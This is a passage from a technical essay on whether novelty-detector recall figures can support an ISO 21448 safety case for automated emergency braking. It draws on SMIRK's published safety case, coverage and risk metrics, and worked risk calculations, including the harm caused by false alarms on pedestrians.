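Software updates affect the estimates differently. The missing mass depends on the roads and the categories, so its estimate still holds after an update. The engineers can get a new recall figure the same day by running the new detector on the 40 stored objects, as long as they did not use those recordings to develop it. But new software may drive differently, so the mile count for the 3/n bound strictly has to restart at zero. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace another 275 million miles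 would take more than a year.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, which it describes as common practice in vehicle safety research, and evaluates each new version separately before release. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service to date, but using the pooled miles as evidence about the next version assumes that the update introduced no serious new fault.

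Finally, the missing mass adds up the probabilities of unseen types and ignores how much harm each type does. Suppose one kind of object appears once in 10 million kilometres and usually causes a fatal crash. The campaign of 100,000 segments has a 1% chance of recording it, and the object adds almost nothing to the missing mass of 0.0004. Yet the fleet would meet it about 15 times a year. Engineers can sample dangerous places more heavily and correct the weights afterwards, but only if they know which places are dangerous.

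## What detector results can support in an ISO 21448 safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In theirs, the braking engineers could cite recall of 97% on their own outliers, 75% in the blind trial and 70% on first encounters. Whether a figure helps depends on what they use it to claim and what ISO 21448 requires them to show.

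### What the clause on unknown scenarios requires

Clause 11 of the 2022 edition covers unknown scenarios and requires developers to produce two documents: validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) states that the results must demonstrate that this risk meets the acceptance criterion. The recommended methods include exploring scenarios in real traffic and long-term fleet testing.

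No heading in the standard's contents list mentions novelty detectors. A detector would fit most naturally under Clause 8, on functional modifications, whose headings include "System modification" and "Handing over authority". It would then count as a measure that reduces risk, whereas Clause 11 concerns the risk that remains after all such measures. A recall figure is therefore relevant to Clause 11 only if engineers can translate it into a change in that remaining risk.

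Betschinske and colleagues work through ISO's own example, an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The acceptable rate comes from rear-end collisions among human drivers. If drivers cover M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is

B = M / A

With 500 billion kilometres and 500,000 collisions, B is one million kilometres, so the acceptance criterion a is one event per million kilometres. The validation target is the distance the car must drive without braking for no reason:

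τ = −ln(α) / a

Here α is the largest acceptable probability that a car that doesn't meet the criterion passes the test by luck. At 5%, the target is about 3 million kilometres, which is the 3/n bound solved for n. If the car brakes unjustifiably even once before then, it fails. The developers can't make up for it by driving further, because that would give a bad car extra chances to pass.

This target is stricter than necessary, since most unjustified braking doesn't hurt anyone. An annex to the standard therefore lets developers divide the criterion by the probability that braking leads to harm. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in half of all cases of unjustified braking, its driver cannot react in time in 40% of those, and half of the resulting collisions are severe enough to count. The probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the car may brake for no reason ten times as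 often, and the target falls to 300,000 kilometres.

Like any 3/n bound, the result also covers objects that nobody listed, as long as the route resembles later driving. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to shorten such tests and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads. The ten include simulation and Bayesian statistics, but not measuring a detector's recall on chosen outliers.

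A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, both it and ISO 21448 require developers to specify spatial edge cases, such as unusual layouts of the surroundings. Specifying these cases usefully extends the list of known hazards, but it does not measure the risk from hazards still missing from the list.

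### What SMIRK's safety case shows

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian-recognition component, including its detector. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence for a machine-learning component.

The outliers were five plain shapes from the simulator's catalogue. The cylinder was used during development, the sphere and the cone for internal tests, and the cube and the pyramid for verification by engineers who had not worked on the model. With the detector switched on, none of the four test shapes passed as a pedestrian in either test. In the simulated drives, the car never braked for a shape.

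This is a proper held-out test, but it covers only four kinds of outlier, all plain geometric bodies like the cylinder. Even if these were a random sample of all unfamiliar kinds, detecting all four would show with 95% confidence only that the detector handles more than about 47% of such kinds.

The independent verification also measured the detector's effect on pedestrians. The table gives results for the network alone and with the detector.

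| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pedestrian detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five frames with at least two misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK meets its requirement on false detections only with the detector, but adding the detector raises the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The limit in the last row is doubtful, because the written requirement is that 99% of sequences must be free of repeated misses, which would make the limit 1%. SMIRK meets a 1% limit only without the detector.

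The verification images show a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, and nearly all the additional misses involve the worker. Switching on the detector raised the number of misses from 54 to 2,600 for the worker and from 74 to 87 for the woman. The training images contained no construction workers, so the detector probably flagged him because of his unfamiliar clothes. If so, it correctly identified him as unlike the training data, but the system responded wrongly by not braking. The effect on complete drives was milder, as SMIRK braked for the worker in all four simulated test drives that include him.

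Borg and colleagues conclude that they have provided sufficient evidence that the component is safe within its operational design domain, which is limited to clear daylight and excludes other traffic. The simulator contains only what the developers script, so tests can include only objects they already know about. The safety case therefore supports a claim about listed hazards but does not estimate the risk from unlisted ones.

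### Detector performance as risk and coverage

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) argue that the ISO 21448 process should lead to a requirement for a "supervisor", their term for a detector that can reject a network's input. They connect its performance to safety through coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and risk, the share of errors among those. An accepted outlier always counts as an error because the network has no correct class for it. A stricter supervisor usually lowers risk but also reduces coverage.

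One of their measures is the coverage that remains when the supervisor is strict enough to restore the network's normal accuracy. This coverage can fall when the network improves, because there is a higher accuracy to restore. In one comparison, better training raised a network's accuracy from 89.8% to 94.6% and the supervisor's AUROC from 82.4% to 87.5%, but this coverage fell from 46.6% to 41.8%. An extended version of the study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, therefore adds the coverage at a fixed error rate of 10%.

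Coverage at a fixed error rate depends heavily on the outliers used in the test. For one network with the ODIN supervisor, coverage at 10% error was 50% when the outliers were house numbers and 49% when they were everyday photographs. With random noise, it was only 10%, and the AUROC was 5.5%, because the supervisor rated the noise as more normal than the real photographs.

The measure also depends on how common outliers are, and these tests used as many outliers as ordinary images. Suppose a supervisor accepts 90% of ordinary images, of which the network gets 5% wrong, and 20% of outliers. In an equal mixture, 22% of the accepted inputs are errors. If only one input in 1,000 is an outlier, the error rate is 5.0%, and it would be 5.1% if the supervisor accepted every outlier. On the road, the error rate would therefore barely differ between a good supervisor and a useless one. The measure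 also gives a harmless misclassification the same weight as one that makes the car brake in front of a lorry.

*When and How Severely* (2026) includes severity in an ISO 21448 argument for vision-language-action driving models, which produce driving actions from images and text. The paper sets a separate limit on sensor noise for each of six scenarios and pairs it with a criterion for severe outcomes. Two disturbances with the same average error can then get different safety ratings if one causes severe outcomes more often. This is closer to what a safety case needs, but the developers have already listed sensor noise as a condition, so the argument belongs to Area 2.

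### Three claims about a detector

The braking engineers could use their detector to support three claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The detector reduces the risk from listed hazards | Recall on each listed kind, tests of what the car does after an alarm, and a comparison with the harm from false alarms |
| The detector reduces the risk in Area 3 by an unknown amount | Successful detection of objects that the developers had not anticipated, and the same comparison of harms |
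| The detector's recall shows that the risk in Area 3 is acceptably small | Upper bounds on how often novel hazardous encounters occur, on how many the detector misses, and on the harm after misses and after alarms |

Tests on chosen outliers are the right evidence for a claim about listed hazards. Engineers should report the results separately for each kind of outlier, because an average recall of 97% could hide a recall of 88% on debris. They can also claim that the detector helps identify when the car has left its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a European car that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. They distinguish this from a rare European sign that the network failed to learn, which is still within the domain. Engineers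 can test both cases once they have thought of them.

To claim an unquantified reduction in Area 3, the engineers need to show that the detector catches at least some objects they had not anticipated. The detector flagged 27 of 36 new kinds of object in the blind trial and 18 of 30 unlisted objects in the sampling campaign, and both results are decent evidence of this. But the detector can still increase total risk if its false alarms do more harm than its correct alarms prevent.

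Only the claim that recall shows the risk is acceptably small would satisfy Clause 11, and that claim requires a calculation.

### The risk sum

Suppose the car meets novel objects that its network would mistake for pedestrians at a rate of λ per hour. If the detector's recall on them is r, and a missed one leads to harm with probability h, then

risk = λ × (1 − r) × h

This follows a pattern in the standard's annex, where developers multiply the rate of a triggering condition by the probability that the system then behaves hazardously. Let λ be 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one such encounter in 10,000 hours, and let h be 0.1, as in the ghost-braking example. The acceptance criterion is 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour.

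| Recall used in the sum | Where the figure comes from | Risk per hour | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | The engineers' own outliers | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Met |
| 70% | First encounters, best estimate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Not met |
| 55% | First encounters, lower bound | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Not met |
| 0% | No credit for the detector | 10⁻⁵ | Not met |

The detector needs a recall of at least 90% on these objects to meet the criterion. Only the 97% measured on the chosen outliers is that high, and it describes a different population. If the engineers used it anyway, their risk estimate would be 15 times lower than one based on the lower bound from first encounters.

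Even the lower bound of 55% may be too high. It is based on all the new objects in the campaign, but the risk calculation requires recall on only those that the network would mistake for pedestrians. Of the 12 objects the detector missed, 3 were of this kind. If 4 of the 28 it flagged were too, recall on these dangerous objects would be 4 out of 7, or 57%, with an interval from about 25% to 84%. At the lower end of that interval, the risk would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

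The engineers also cannot avoid this problem by treating the network and the detector as independent safeguards. Betschinske and colleagues point out that developers may claim redundancy only if the parts share no failure modes. In the earlier example of 1,000 novel objects, the network mistook 69 for pedestrians, and the detector missed 5.9% of all the objects. If their errors were independent, the detector would have missed about 4 of those 69. It actually missed about 30, because both the network and the detector had trouble with objects that look like people.

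### Counting misses directly

If the engineers estimate λ and r separately, each estimate has its own uncertainty. Under the annex's rule, two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence give a combined result with at least 90% confidence.

The engineers could instead count the dangerous novel objects that the detector misses. The rate of these events is λ × (1 − r), so they don't need to know the recall. If they record 300,000 hours of representative driving and find no such miss, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Multiplied by 0.1, this is 10⁻⁶, which just meets the criterion. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about four months. Counting harmful events directly would require 3 million hours without one.

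The saving depends on the 0.1 being right and on reviewers being able to find the novel objects without the detector's help. A good detector could also fail the test. In 300,000 hours the car would meet about 30 dangerous novel objects, and a detector with a true recall of 97% would have about a 59% chance of missing at least one. The engineers would then need a longer test, planned in advance to allow for a few misses.

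### Alarms that do not make the car safe

The risk sum assumes that the car is safe whenever the detector raises an alarm. If an alarm on a dangerous novel object still leads to harm with probability g, the sum becomes

risk = λ × [(1 − r) × h + r × g]

With a recall of 97% and g at 1%, the alarms add 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ to the original 3 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which no longer meets the criterion. At least 99.3% of these alarms would have to end safely to meet it.

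Whether this is realistic depends on how the car responds to a flagged object. SMIRK doesn't brake for one, which is safe if the object is a plastic bag. If it is a cow, the car relies on the driver or another assistance system to brake. Borg and colleagues can argue that a driver is there to take over, but a driverless car needs a different response. If it stopped abruptly at every alarm, the detector would cause the ghost braking it was meant to prevent. Slowing down gradually would be safer in many places, but the engineers would have to test that too.

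False alarms on pedestrians are missing from the sum altogether, because they contribute to a different hazard. Developers have to evaluate each hazardous behaviour separately, according to Betschinske and colleagues, so the engineers need a second calculation for missed pedestrians. Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, the detector wrongly prevents this in 3% of cases, and the driver then fails to react in 10% of those. The added risk is

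10⁻³ × 0.03 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The 3% is roughly the increase in SMIRK's share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres, but that share counts single frames, and the share of failed braking manoeuvres could be quite different. In this example, the detector's false alarms cause ten times as much harm as the novel objects it would miss at a recall of 97%, which an engineer who calculated only the risk of ghost braking would not notice.

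### Fitting a detector without numerical credit

The engineers might reply that they never needed the 97%. They can install the detector as an extra precaution and show that the car meets the acceptance criterion without it.

Deciding to install a detector requires much less evidence than claiming that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the example, a detector with recall r prevents r × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour and causes 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the two kinds of harm are equally severe and alarms on novel objects end safely, the detector prevents more harm than it causes whenever its recall on dangerous novel objects exceeds 30%. A lower bound of 55% on that recall would justify installing it, even though the same bound is far too low to meet the acceptance criterion.

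ISO 21448 allows developers to judge whether a risk is acceptable by whether it is as low as reasonably practicable. This means reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than the benefit is worth. Developers who use this principle would find it hard to justify leaving out a cheap detector with a clear net benefit, even if nobody could say exactly how large the benefit was.

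A detector can also help after the car goes on sale, because the images it flags during field monitoring can show developers objects that belong on the hazard list. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond to such alerts, including what to do immediately, how to assess the impact and how to correct the problem.

But without credit for the detector, the risk in the example is 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the limit, so the engineers have to reduce it tenfold in some other way. They could restrict the system to roads where dangerous novel objects are ten times rarer, if they can show that such roads exist. They could make the car brake less hard, which would make ghost braking less dangerous but protect real pedestrians less well. Or they could test the complete car, with the detector installed, for long enough to meet the validation target. That test would include the detector's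 effects on ghost braking, so nobody would have to estimate its recall.

Even if the engineers give the detector no credit for its benefits, they must still count the harm it causes. The 3 × 10⁻⁶ from false alarms on pedestrians counts in full towards the risk of missed pedestrians. If the acceptance criterion for that hazard is also 10⁻⁶ per hour, these false alarms alone make the car fail it.
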